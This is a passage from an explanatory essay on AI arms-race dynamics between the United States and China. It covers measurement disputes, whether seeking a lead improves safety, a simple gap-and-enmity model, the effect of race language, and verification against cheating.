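Even physical measurements can mislead. In the 1980s, the United States estimated the size of Soviet underground nuclear tests from seismic waves, which travel differently through different rock. According to Hafemeister, who worked on nuclear testing at the State Department, the estimates did not allow enough for the differences in rock between the American and Soviet test sites, so Soviet tests looked larger than they were. In 1987 a government committee split three to three on whether the Soviet Union had probably broken a treaty limiting the size of tests, and President Reagan accused it of a "likely" violation. Measurements at the Soviet site in 1988 helped to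 correct the error, and the United States withdrew the charge in 1990. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that current tests of its abilities are imprecise. Rival governments could easily disagree about who is ahead, even if they saw the same scores.

### Does seeking a lead make a state safer?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), argued that a healthy American lead would leave room to use part of it for safety. The 2013 model supports this, as long as the leader does use it that way and nothing else changes. Others want a lead mainly to win. President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence.

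Rendall and colleagues argue that trying to be first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, makes the race faster and more dangerous. The United States might lose the race, the rivalry might lead to war, and either side might lose control of what it builds. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint could prompt China to start racing.

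Under the 2013 rule, a bigger lead raises the leader's safety level only if the effort to gain it raises the gap by a larger proportion than it raises the rival's enmity. If the gap is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6. If a national effort widens the gap to 0.4 and the rival does not react, the level rises to 0.8. If the effort also alarms the rival so much that enmity rises to 0.8, the level falls to 0.5. The rival might also speed up in reply, and then the gap might not widen at all.

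Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, object both to racing and to describing AI development as a race. They warn that race language can make states feel less secure and cooperation harder, even if no race is under way, and they suggest describing AI as a shared project instead.

How much language matters depends on the game the states are in. In the version of the two-company example with a 30 per cent risk of disaster, each player hurries unless its trust in the other is above about 78 per cent. Talk of a race could therefore start one if it lowered each player's trust from 85 to 70 per cent. In the version with a 20 per cent risk, each player hurries whatever it expects the other to do, so friendlier language would change nothing unless it also reduced enmity or led to an enforceable agreement. Race models cannot settle which version is closer to the real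 contest between the United States and China, because they assume the players are competing to finish first.

A state can also widen its margin against cheating without extending its lead, by detecting violations sooner or preparing its response in advance. These measures are less likely than a longer lead to alarm a rival, unless the inspections reveal too much. They help more when a secret programme could move quickly. In the example where the laggard's programme runs at twice the leader's normal speed, responding one month sooner gives inspectors as much extra time as two more months of lead.
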